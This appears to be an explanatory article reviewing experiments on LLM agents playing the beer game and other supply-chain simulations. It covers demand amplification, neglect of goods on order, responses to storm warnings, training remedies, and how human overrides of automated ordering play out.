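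1 + 2nw + 2n²w²/(2 − w)

Here w is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order, and n is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. If w is 0.2 and n is 4, the factor is about 3.3. Suppose every agent's target wobbles with a standard deviation of just one case. The retailer's orders then have a standard deviation of 1.4 cases, and the factory's have one of at least 10. (The model allows negative orders, which a real chain wouldn't.)

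Demand was the same in all 30 earlier runs, but it rose partway through each one. The researchers then removed that rise by having customers buy 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, modestly near the retailer and increasingly towards the factory.

This is close to the test suggested at the end of the previous section, in which four programs face constant, known demand. But the standard prompt didn't tell these agents that customers would keep buying 4 cases, so some of the trouble may have come from their guesses about demand.

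### Why voting didn't help

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the researchers tried collecting 10 and then 100 answers for every order and using the most common one. Orders still varied between runs about as much as before, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, so asking again only repeats the same poor reasoning. That explains why the orders were bad, but it doesn't fully explain why they differed, because a model that made the same mistake every time would be consistently wrong.

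Near-ties could explain the rest. If 40 of 100 answers are "8 cases" and 38 are "12 cases", the most common answer could easily change from one run to the next. The two runs would then have different stocks and backlogs, so their agents would no longer be answering the same question. The chain can then enlarge the difference, as in the model above.

### What made the orders steadier?

The simplest remedy that worked was a spending cap. Each agent had a fixed budget, so it couldn't place enormous orders during a shortage. The researchers also tried giving every agent the current week's customer demand, and rewording each agent's goal from minimising "total costs" to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. The table shows how each change affected average costs in the 20-week game.

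| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| Shared customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Reworded goal | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |

The researchers describe the effect of rewording as negligible for the stronger models, but a 70% increase does not seem negligible. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because results vary so much between identical games. A firm should still test even harmless-looking prompt changes before using them.

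Giving GPT-4o mini a five-week demand history and a volatility analysis cut its costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone.

The cap had a much larger effect in the 25-week game. It reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive run by 45%, and it cut the relative variation between runs from 26% to 12%. This may be because differences between runs grow over time, so a longer game has more extreme orders for the cap to block.

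Choosing the cap is harder outside a simulation. In the 25-week game, the researchers capped each agent's spending so that it could buy about 368 cases in total, twice the 184 that customers bought. A real firm doesn't know its total demand in advance, and if demand tripled, a cap like this would cause the shortages that the agent was supposed to prevent.

### Training the agents together or apart

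The largest improvement came from further training, which the researchers tried on Qwen-3 4B. It worked in four steps.

1. The model plays a batch of complete games, with a copy in each seat.
2. The researchers' program compares the costs that followed each decision with the costs in the other games in the batch.
3. It changes the model to make decisions with lower-than-average costs more likely and the others less likely.
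4. The updated model plays a new batch.

Training cut the average cost of the 25-week game from $1,585 to $952 and the most expensive of 30 runs from $2,847 to $1,353. The relative variation between runs fell from 26% to 13%. Demand was random in the practice games, while in the test it jumped from 4 to 8 cases, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right orders.

The researchers then repeated the training without cooperation between the four stages. Each stage had its own copy of the model and learned only from its own costs. After this training, the chain's average cost was higher than with the original model, and extreme orders persisted.

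The cause of the difference is uncertain. The researchers attribute it to cost information from the whole chain, but in the successful version they scored each decision by the later costs of the agent's own stage, because this worked better than using the team's total. The clearest remaining difference is that one shared model learned from all four seats. Its training covered the consequences of bad orders for both buyer and supplier, and every copy improved at the same time. An agent training alone has to adapt to neighbours that are also changing.

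Most real supply chains consist of separate firms. A firm knows its own costs but not its suppliers', so it would naturally train an agent on its own costs. The agent might do better in the firm's tests, particularly if the simulated partners' behavior doesn't change, while the chain as a whole gets worse. To train a shared model, the firms would have to pool their records or let one vendor learn from all of them.

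The evidence comes from one small model in one simulated chain, so it doesn't show that separate training always fails. A firm that can't arrange joint training can still put a spending cap on an untrained agent without anyone else's help. In these experiments, that worked much better than training each stage alone.

### Zero, then 24

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested agents in a chain with somewhat different rules. Four companies trade for 12 periods. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3. Unfilled orders disappear instead of joining a backlog, and no company can spend more cash than it has. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

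Amar used three small models and two simple policies. Each played both versions of the game with three sequences of customer demand. The table shows the average bullwhip ratios at the two ends of the chain.

| | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, fire | Orders of zero, no fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through policy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0% |
| Order-up-to policy | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 | 17% |
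| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 | 60% |

All three models amplified demand, with ratios of 7 to 25 at the retailer. The order-up-to policy is the fairer comparison because it shows how much amplification comes from ordinary forecasting in this chain. GLM was close to that policy, while DeepSeek was much worse at every stage.

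Much of the amplification came from batching. In one typical game, GPT-6 Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders have a variance of about 91. If customer demand always stays within 3 units of 12, its variance can't exceed 9, so the bullwhip ratio is at least 10. Placing an order costs nothing in this game, so the agents had no reason to let their stock run down and then order a large batch.

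The agents' orders still swung, even though they had more chance to coordinate than beer game players do. Each company could post a public message every period, and more than half of each model's messages contained information such as orders, stock or forecasts.

### When no answer counts as zero

When a request to a model failed in Amar's first round, the software recorded an order of zero and a broken rule, so some of the zeros weren't the models' decisions. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 orders and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. Luna's requests failed because they exceeded a per-minute limit. DeepSeek's answers were cut off at a length limit, and after Amar tripled it, seven still failed because the model used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning before answering.

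A single failed request, recorded as an order of zero, can make a steady agent look erratic. Eleven orders of 12 units and one of zero have a variance of 11, which is more than customers' orders could have. Amar now records failed requests separately from decisions. Long and colleagues had a similar problem with two other models, which failed to give their order in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

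These zeros are data errors in a study of how agents decide, but in a working supply chain they would affect real orders. If a firm's software treats a missing answer as an order for nothing, the supplier receives no order that week and may cut its own orders. A supervisor would want an alert when an answer is missing, and probably a default such as repeating the customer's latest order.

### The same cards, a different game

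After fixing most of the failures, Amar ran the DeepSeek and Luna games again with the same prompts and customer demand. Luna's games with the fire had no failed requests in either round, so any difference between them could only come from randomness in the model's answers. The table shows their bullwhip ratios.

| Demand sequence | Retailer, first and second run | Factory, first and second run | Supplier, first and second run |
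|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, 13.6 | 88.6, 132.6 | 8.0, 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, 8.5 | 6.9, 113.4 | 6.6, 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2, 14.3 | 83.1, 52.2 | 94.2, 28.0 |

With the first demand sequence, the supplier's ratio was 17 times as high in the second run as in the first. The retailer's ratios barely changed. This looks very much like agent bullwhip, in a game with different rules and a different model.

Differences this large can change a conclusion. In the first round, the fire seemed to have no effect on the variability of the factory's orders. The average ratio was 64 without a fire and 60 with one, although some of the games without a fire included failed requests. In the second round, the fire seemed to increase the ratio about sixfold, from 17 to 99.

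Amar acknowledges the experiment's limits. It used three small models, one prompt and three demand sequences, and 12 periods are too few to measure a variance well. GLM's games were never repeated. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the pass-through policy at every stage, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the order-up-to policy. The exact ratios and any ranking of how the models coped with the fire are much less reliable than these findings.

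### A calm chain and a storm warning

Some chains of language models don't amplify demand. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in a 40-day version of the beer game. Each model ran all four stages with the same ten sequences of customer demand. In normal weather, the average bullwhip ratio was below 1 at every stage for all four models.

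In the same simulated chain, by contrast, Sterman's formula with the average values for his human players produced a ratio that rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory.

The agents had better information than those in the other experiments. Their prompts gave the exact range of customer demand, the size of the supply line and a record of every past day. They may also be better models. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

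Although their orders were steady, the chains cost more to run than under an order-up-to policy: 4% more with Terra, 16% with Sol, 44% with Opus and 77% with Sonnet. The Opus and Sonnet chains held much more stock. A supervisor who watched only the bullwhip ratio would have rated all four highly.

On day 11, every agent received a storm warning that a port supplying the importer, the second stage from the factory, had a 50% chance of closing for three days. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure, so a reasonable response to the first warning is for the importer alone to stock about 6 extra units.

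When the update raised the chance to 70%, a chain that followed this rule ordered 14 extra units in total, because the factory had to replace what the importer took. Terra's chain ordered 12.5 extra units, Sol's 26, Sonnet's 33 and Opus's 47. In the last three chains, even the retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although they didn't buy through the port. This drew beer away from the importer just before its supply might be cut off.

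On average, the warning made all four chains more expensive, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. The Opus and Sonnet chains cost more with the warning on all ten demand sequences, and on average it saved them no money even when the port did close. Supervisors who had tested these agents only in normal weather would have seen no sign of the problem.

Joo and colleagues used only one answer for each situation, so their results can't show how much the same chain would vary between runs. A chain with steady orders in ten games may still have high costs in the eleventh. Finding out requires repeating the same game many times, as the researchers did with Qwen-3 4B.

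## Do AI agents make the same mistake about goods on order?

Most of the language models in these experiments gave too little weight to goods on order, as people do, but some counted nearly all of them. In the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra counted 69% to 90% of its goods on order, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted at most 27%. The average human player in Sterman's experiment counted 34%.

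Neglecting goods on order doesn't always make orders swing. Sonnet neglected them and still ordered steadily in normal weather, because it barely reacted to gaps in its stock. The neglect probably caused harm mostly after a storm warning gave the agents a reason to order more.

### How to measure it

An agent that writes "I have allowed for incoming shipments" may not have done so. Researchers therefore look at the orders. They record each order along with the agent's stock and supply line at the time, and fit a regression, which estimates how much the order changes when one of these changes and the others stay the same:

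Order = constant + a × net stock + b × supply line + other terms

The other terms usually include the incoming order, the latest delivery and a time trend. In Sterman's ordering rule, a equals −alpha and b equals −alpha × beta, so b/a equals beta, the share of the supply line that the agent counts.

| | Change in the order when stock rises by 10 | Change in the order when the supply line rises by 10 | Share counted |
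|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | −2.5 | −2.5 | 100% |
| Half counting | −2.5 | −1.25 | 50% |
| Complete neglect | −2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Croson and Donohue's students | −2.4 | −0.3 | 13% |

The method has two weaknesses. An agent that orders 4 units every day, whatever happens, has zeros in both columns, so the share is meaningless. And an agent that tends to repeat yesterday's order will order more when its supply line is large, because the supply line consists of its own recent orders. In a regression, this habit could look like neglect, so it helps to include the agent's previous order as another term, as Joo and colleagues did.

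A supervisor could also test an AI agent more directly by giving it the same situation twice, with 12 units on order in one version and 22 in the other, and checking whether it orders less in the second. Nobody can run this test cleanly on a person, who would remember the first version.

### Chains of DeepSeek and GPT agents

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, applied the regression to beer games played by language models. They used two standard models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger models that reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Some chains had the same model in all four seats, while others had a stronger model in one seat and the standard model from the same company in the other three. As in Croson and Donohue's game, customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, and the experiment treated this range as known. They ran 32 games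 of 20 weeks with each set-up.

In every set-up, orders varied more the closer the agent was to the factory. The agents also gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock in every set-up, including those where all four could see one another's stock and backlogs (p < 0.001 each time).

That p-value comes from a sign test, which counts how often the supply-line weight was the smaller of the two. It shows that the agents underweighted the supply line but not by how much, since agents that always counted 90% of it would get the same result as agents that always counted 10%. The regression also had no term for the previous order, so a habit of repeating orders may account for some of the apparent neglect.

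The instructions may also have contributed. Each agent was told to decide from its demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries. Arriving deliveries don't include orders still in the mail or in the supplier's backlog, so an agent may have had to work out that part of its supply line itself.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same test on simpler programs. A conventional formula that subtracts incoming goods from its target showed no underweighting (p = 0.99), but two kinds of program that had learned to order by trial and error did underweight the supply line. Those programs were not trained on human writing, so an agent can evidently acquire this habit without copying it from people.

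| | Median variance of orders, own stage only | Median variance, all stock visible | Average cost, own stage only | Average cost, all stock visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | $751 | $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | $487 | $407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | $642 | $586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | $567 | $412 |
| Students in Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Students in Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | – | – |

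When agents shared information, orders were steadier and costs were lower for all four models. However, agents that could see the whole chain were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to rely solely on their own state. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the new goal.

### When one better agent makes the chain worse

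Costs fell when all four agents used the stronger model. When only the wholesaler, distributor or factory used it, and the agents couldn't see one another's stock, that stage's own costs fell, but the chain's total cost and the variance of orders were higher than with four weaker agents. Upgrading only the retailer helped a little.

Jiang and colleagues blame a combination of neglect and self-interest. The stronger agent still sees only the distorted orders that reach its own stage and still gives too little weight to goods already on order, but it is now better at reducing its own costs. Suppose a wholesaler is 10 cases short. A weaker agent might order 3 extra this week and a few more next week. A stronger one might order all 10 at once, which clears its own backlog sooner but may empty the distributor's stock. If that happens, the distributor pays for the resulting backlog and places an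 even larger order with the factory.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Calling the agents selfish is also a little unfair, because the prompt told each one to "minimize the cost" and the experiment scored each stage on its own costs. An obvious next step would be to score the upgraded agent partly on its partners' costs, as Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues did with their agent.

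A firm that buys a better ordering agent could easily miss the harm, because the extra costs would appear in its suppliers' accounts.

In a companion study, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighbouring stages share information, as two firms with a contract might. This helped about as much as sharing across the whole chain, whichever pair did it. They then replaced the two agents that shared information in a chain of small Llama models with stronger models. Orders became about as steady as in a chain made up entirely of a mid-sized Qwen model.

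The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the companion study, two neighbours improved together and could see each other's stock, while in the original only one agent improved and it could not see its neighbours' stock. A firm might therefore do better to upgrade its ordering jointly with one supplier than alone, although nobody has yet tested this outside a simulation.

### Four newer models

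Joo and colleagues measured the size of the neglect as well as its direction. The ranges below cover the four stages of each chain.

| | Share of a stock gap closed per day | Share of the supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13–28% | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 14–25% | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18–25% | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6–8% | 27% or less |
| Sterman's average player (per week) | 26% | 34% |

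Terra, Sol and Opus reacted to stock gaps about as strongly as Sterman's players, or a little less, but took much more account of goods still on order. Sonnet counted 27% of those goods at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler. At the retailer and factory, it ordered slightly more when more goods were already on their way.

Sonnet's neglect of goods on order did little to destabilise its chain because the model reacted so weakly. With a four-day delay and a beta of 0, a single stage's swings grow only if alpha exceeds about 0.45, and Sonnet's was below 0.1. Such weak reactions can, however, leave stock far from its target for weeks.

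### What the storm warning did

The 50% warning came on day 11, six days before the port that supplies the importer might close. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer had to order on day 11 or 12 to get extra stock through the port in time. The update on day 15 came too late for that, but the importer could still stop ordering more.

Suppose the importer wants 6 extra units and adds 2 to each day's order. If it counts the units already on order, it stops after three days. If it doesn't, it keeps adding 2 a day because none of the extra units have arrived, and by day 15 it has ordered 10 extra units. In the regressions, a higher stated probability in the warning raised orders at 14 of the 16 stages, even after accounting for any gap in stock. At the Opus importer, a 50% warning added about 2.4 units to each day's order.

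The cheapest response would have been for the importer alone to stock up slightly. Holding 3 extra units during the 50% warning saved an order-up-to chain about 8 cost units, or roughly 1% of its costs, on the ten demand sequences the agents faced. The agents therefore could lose much more from the warning than they could gain.

When every company stocks up, the importer can end up with less. If each company wants 6 extra units, the retailer orders 6 more than usual and the wholesaler orders 12 more, to cover the retailer's 6 and its own. The importer then needs 18 extra units to end up with 6. But orders take two days to reach a supplier, so the importer first sees the wholesaler's extra order on day 13. By then it is too late to get replacements through the port, so the importer ships stock it can't replace just before its supply stops.

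In simulations with the order-up-to policy, when all four stages added the buffer and the port closed after the 70% update, the importer's backlog rose from 108 to 147 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day), and the chain's cost rose by 78, or 11%. The retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days, so customers got better service. The game charges the same for a unit owed to another company as for one owed to a customer, so a firm that cares mainly about its customers might reasonably accept some of this extra cost.

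| | Average change in cost from the warning | Change after a correct 70% warning | Change after a 30% update, port stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to, importer adds 6 units | −2 | −25 | +20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +17 (3%) | +10 | +28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +26 (4%) | +6 | +43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +62 (7%) | +68 | +55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +169 (16%) | +204 | +144 |

(The order-up-to chain raises its buffer to 8.4 units after a 70% update and lowers it to 3.6 after a 30% one.)

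Sonnet's chain lost the most, although Opus's ordered more extra stock while the warning was in force. Sonnet ordered late, with only 27% of its extra orders coming on days 11 and 12, compared with 51% for Terra. From day 16 to day 19, Sonnet's chain ordered 31 units more than it had in a closure without a warning, while the other three ordered less because they had already stocked up. Sonnet's wholesaler drained the importer's stock before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled.

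This is what we would expect if the agents neglected the supply line. But the evidence that neglect caused the losses comes from only four models, and the pattern isn't perfect. Sol and Opus counted similar shares of their supply lines, yet the warning cost Opus's chain more than twice as much as Sol's. Joo and colleagues suggest adding each agent's inventory position to its prompt, which would test the explanation directly.

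The experiment also ran every model at low reasoning effort, with one prompt wording and only ten demand sequences. The prompt asked for an order and one short sentence of explanation, with no working. Sonnet might count much more of its supply line if it worked through the calculation first.

False alarms deserve particular attention in testing because runs in which the port stayed open accounted for 83% of Terra's average loss and 90% of Sol's. A firm that tested these agents only on storms that closed the port would have missed most of the losses.

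### Why were these chains calm when others swung?

All four chains had bullwhip ratios below 1 in normal weather. The small models Amar tested had ratios from 7 to 179. Part of this gap comes from the ratio itself.

| | Joo and colleagues | Amar | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two Claude and two GPT models from 2026 | Three small models from 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 |
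| Customer demand per period | 0 to 8 | 9 to 15 | 0 to 8 |
| Periods until an order normally arrives | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Unfilled orders | Wait in a backlog | Disappear | Wait in a backlog |
| Length of a game | 40 periods | 12 periods | 20 periods |
| Goal | Lowest cost for the whole chain | Highest score for one company | Lowest cost for one stage |
| Amplification | None in normal weather | Strong | In every set-up |

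Suppose an agent alternates between ordering nothing and ordering twice the average demand. In Amar's chain, its orders alternate between 0 and 24, which gives them a variance of 144. Customer demand has a variance of 4 if every number from 9 to 15 is equally likely, so the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 36. In the chain used by Joo and colleagues, the same pattern produces orders of 0 and 8, which have a variance of 16. Demand there has a variance of 6.7, so the ratio is only 2.4.

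The order-up-to policies differ in the same direction. Amar's had a ratio of 41 at the supplier without a fire, while the one in the typhoon experiment never exceeded 1.2 in normal weather. Amar's policy revises its target as it updates its forecast, while the other's target is fixed. Each model's ratio should therefore be compared only with the benchmark from its own chain. The four newer models still do well on that comparison, with steadier orders than their benchmark.

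Lost sales may also matter, but the direction of their effect is unclear. When a supplier runs short in Amar's game, the missing units never arrive, so an agent has good reason to discount some of what it ordered. But there is also no growing backlog that could prompt it to order more.

The comparison with Jiang and colleagues is more informative, because both experiments took their demand, delays and costs largely from the same earlier studies. Neither delays nor lost sales can explain why one set of chains amplified demand and the other didn't. Among the remaining differences, Jiang and colleagues used newer models, ran longer games, gave the agents a shared goal, and included the exact supply line and the full history in the prompt, whereas Amar's agents saw only their last six periods.

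A clear prompt may not be enough, though. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that sharing data on goods in transit did little to help their agents and often made the bullwhip effect worse. They, too, list neglect of these goods among the models' systematic errors.

Demand in the typhoon experiment also never shifted, so an agent that knew the average was 4 could do reasonably well by ordering about 4 every day. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) reports another beer game, in which customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Orders swung for more than ten rounds even though the agents shared their orders and reasoning. When the agents also shared how their decisions would respond to changed conditions, the chain settled within three or four rounds and its cost fell by 42%. Nobody has reported how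 Terra or Opus would handle a similar jump in demand.

Swings in orders don't prove that agents neglect goods on order, either. Amar's agents often explained an order of zero by citing their stock and incoming shipments, which suggests that they knew what was coming but ordered in bursts. Amar has published every decision, so somebody could check this by running the regression.

Finding out which differences matter would be fairly cheap, since Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar. Researchers could run the small models in the typhoon chain and the newer models in Amar's chain. They could also remove the supply-line figure from the prompt, shorten the history and raise demand without warning, making one change at a time and repeating each game many times.

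### Do the agents vary as much as people do?

Agents that resemble people on average might still not make the extreme decisions that some people make. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's beer game. The models often reproduced an experiment's main effect, but their answers usually clustered around a few values, while people's answers were more spread out.

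In the beer game, most of the models failed to reproduce the benefit of sharing stock information. But Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, and none of the three experiments with people had met that standard, so the models that failed may have behaved more like people than the models that passed.

The evidence on spread is stronger. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the better models overall, differences in spread made up more than 70% of the gap between its beer game orders and people's. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first tended to move its average closer to people's but helped much less with the spread. Making its answers more random widened the spread but also produced more unusable answers. All 11 models were older ones without built-in reasoning, so the figures may not hold for current models.

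Jiang and colleagues' results show a similar gap. DeepSeek-V3's median order variance was 18.7, close to the 20.5 of the students in Dallas. But its average variance was only 39, compared with 8,434 for the students, a few of whom placed very large orders that raised their average.

Fewer extreme orders would help a firm that wants reliable ordering. But they would make language models less useful as stand-ins for people, for example in rehearsing how human managers would respond to a shortage, because a simulation full of typical players might never include the one hoarder who disrupts the whole supply chain.

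## What happens when people override automated ordering?

An ordering agent that counts everything it has on order can still produce a glut if its supervisor doesn't count those orders too. The supervisor sees an almost empty shelf, decides that the agent has ordered too little, and adds some cases. The agent has usually ordered the missing beer already, so the supervisor repeats the beer game players' mistake.

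### Twelve cases too many

In the single stage from the earlier worked example, an agent closes half of any shortfall each week and counts its whole supply line. If no one intervenes, its stock falls to 0 in week 3 and then climbs back to 12 without overshooting. A supervisor worried by the falling stock might add 6 cases to the agent's order in week 2 and another 6 in week 3.

The result depends on whether the agent counts the added cases. It probably will if the supervisor changes the number in the ordering system, but it may not if the supervisor phones the supplier or if the software records the agent's proposed order rather than the final one. The agent then has no record of the extra beer until it reaches the shelf.

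The table is a derivation from the ordering rule, not data from an experiment. "+ 6" marks the supervisor's additions.

| Week | Stock, no override | Order, no override | Stock, additions counted | Order, additions counted | Stock, additions not counted | Order, additions not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 11 + 6 | 4 | 11 + 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 6.5 + 6 | 0 | 9.5 + 6 |
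| 4 | 6 | 8.75 | 6 | 4.25 | 6 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.4 | 15 | 6.1 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 19.5 | 7.1 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 11.25 | 8.1 | 15.75 | 7.5 | 23.25 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 7.7 |

Stock peaks at 19.5 cases if the agent counts the additions and at 23.25 if it doesn't. The additions prevent no shortage in either version, because beer ordered in week 2 arrives in week 5, and by then the agent's own order from week 1 has started to refill the shelf.

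The agent eventually offsets all 12 added cases by ordering 3 fewer than it otherwise would have, then 4.5 fewer, then 2.25 fewer, and so on. It starts in week 3 if it counts the additions, or in week 5, when the first extra beer arrives, if it doesn't. At the game's price of $0.50 a case per week, the two-week delay raises the cost of storing the additions from $12 to $24.

The supervisor also makes things worse for the supplier. Customers buy 8 cases every week, and without the supervisor, the supplier's incoming orders fall smoothly from 14 cases to 8. With the supervisor, they rise to 17 and then drop to about 4.

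An agent that counts the supervisor's additions can look unresponsive, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who replaced a small order with a large one. It proposes only 6.5 cases in week 3, when the shelf is empty, and 4.25 in week 4. If the supervisor responds by adding another 6, the peak will rise to 21.75.

The inventory position would be a much better guide than the stock on the shelf. In week 3 it is 31 cases, 3 above the agent's target, before anyone places an order.

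Overrides are sometimes right. Suppose the supplier loses the 14 cases that the agent ordered in week 1, and the agent keeps counting them as on order. Its stock will settle at a backlog of 2 cases instead of 12 on hand, and it will never reorder the missing beer. A supervisor who knows about the loss should add 14 cases to one order.

### What the derivation predicts

If supervisors treat an agent's supply line as players treat their own, several things should show up in their records.

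- Overrides should cluster in shortages and mostly be increases. They should be too large, and the goods should arrive after stock has begun to recover.
- The size of an override should depend heavily on what is on the shelf and very little on what is already on order. Supervisors should therefore neglect corrections that are under way.
- One override should make another more likely, because the agent's response to the first looks like a fault.
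- Several supervisors acting separately should do worse than one who can see the whole chain. Their additions would pile up along the chain, as the extra stock did after the typhoon warning: if each of four supervisors adds 6 cases, the factory brews 24 extra.

People may also intervene before anything has gone wrong, as most students with computer partners did in the experiment by Croson and colleagues. But a firm's records rarely show what a supervisor was thinking. The field studies were also not designed to test these predictions, and some of their findings do not fit them well.

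### After a stockout, some managers order less

The prediction that people add stock after a shortage does not hold in the most detailed supermarket data. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* analysed 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. Software proposed each order, and an employee could accept or change it. The table covers the cases in which the software proposed an order.

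| | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 9,361 | 1,982 |
| Employee cut the order | 15% | 21% |
| Employee raised the order | 6% | 4% |

The researchers' explanation is censorship bias, the habit of treating sales as if they were demand. Suppose a shop sells out of its 10 ready meals by noon, when customers would have bought 16. The software estimates the lost sales and proposes a larger order. The employee sees sales of 10, thinks the proposal is excessive, and cuts it.

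After adjusting for other influences, the researchers estimated that a recent stockout made an employee 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut an order, compared with a base rate of 8.6% across all decisions. A proposed order that was large relative to recent orders raised the likelihood of a cut by more. When an employee cut an order after a recent stockout, the predicted chance of another stockout was 37%, compared with 15% after other cuts. Part of that gap exists because some products run out often regardless of what anyone does.

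The sample is smaller than it sounds. One person handled each product group in each store, so the decisions come from about six people.

These stores also differ from the beer game in how they record unmet demand, which could reverse the direction of the error. In the game, unfilled orders stay on the record sheet as a growing backlog, which pushes players to order more, whereas in a shop, disappointed customers leave and the shop has no record of what they wanted. The prediction that supervisors over-order after a shortage therefore probably holds better for wholesalers and factories, where unfilled orders remain visible, than for shops. This chain's deliveries also arrived very reliably within two to four days, so neglecting goods on order could do less damage.

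Other evidence is mixed. Grocery managers override AI systems to avoid empty shelves, presumably by ordering more, according to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*. In a field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers often rushed to order when the system recommended no order. The derivation predicts this, because a system may recommend nothing when enough stock is already on its way. But the managers also delayed orders that the system did recommend, which neglect of the supply line doesn't explain.

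### Do overrides lead to more overrides?

Some indirect evidence suggests that supervisors intervene more heavily when they think an agent has failed. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing its traditional forecasting system with AI. Finnegan McKinley, Rebekah Brau and colleagues found that planners reacted more strongly to errors from AI, making larger adjustments when it performed poorly.

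These studies concerned real forecasting errors. In the derivation, the agent makes no error, so a supervisor would have to mistake its smaller order for an error. It wouldn't be surprising if people did this, but whether they do is an open question.

Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier, seems to have had a similar problem. According to *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* (2010), from the business school IESE, planners worked hard to reschedule open orders and update delivery times, but the firm still filled too few orders on time. IESE calls this kind of instability a planning bullwhip. We can't tell from one company's history whether the rescheduling was a cause of the late orders or only a response to them.

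### When people know something the system doesn't

The clearest case for letting people override automated orders comes from store managers who were solving a problem their software ignored. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of item and store across five supermarkets in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

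The software minimised the cost of stock but didn't account for the work of unpacking deliveries. By ordering early, managers spread that work more evenly, and they also seem to have allowed for the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average level of stock.

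Moving an order forward by a day or two is much safer than adding to it. If the system records the early delivery, it can order less next time, and the total over the week hardly changes. The supervisor in the derivation instead adds unneeded cases to the order.

People can also notice that expected goods aren't coming. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people manage stock with help from a conventional formula and an AI agent. Each person was asked to play three games based on real sales data, each under a different arrangement. In every arrangement with the agent, it received the formula's recommendation. Games were scored on a standardised measure of profit.

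| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| AI agent alone | 0.482 |
| AI agent, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the agent's reasons | 0.534 |

People who had the final say did about 10% better than the agent alone. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The agent sometimes missed this and followed the formula. Late in that game, people correctly ordered more than the agent recommended. In another game, involving blazers, they cut orders in summer and raised them as autumn approached.

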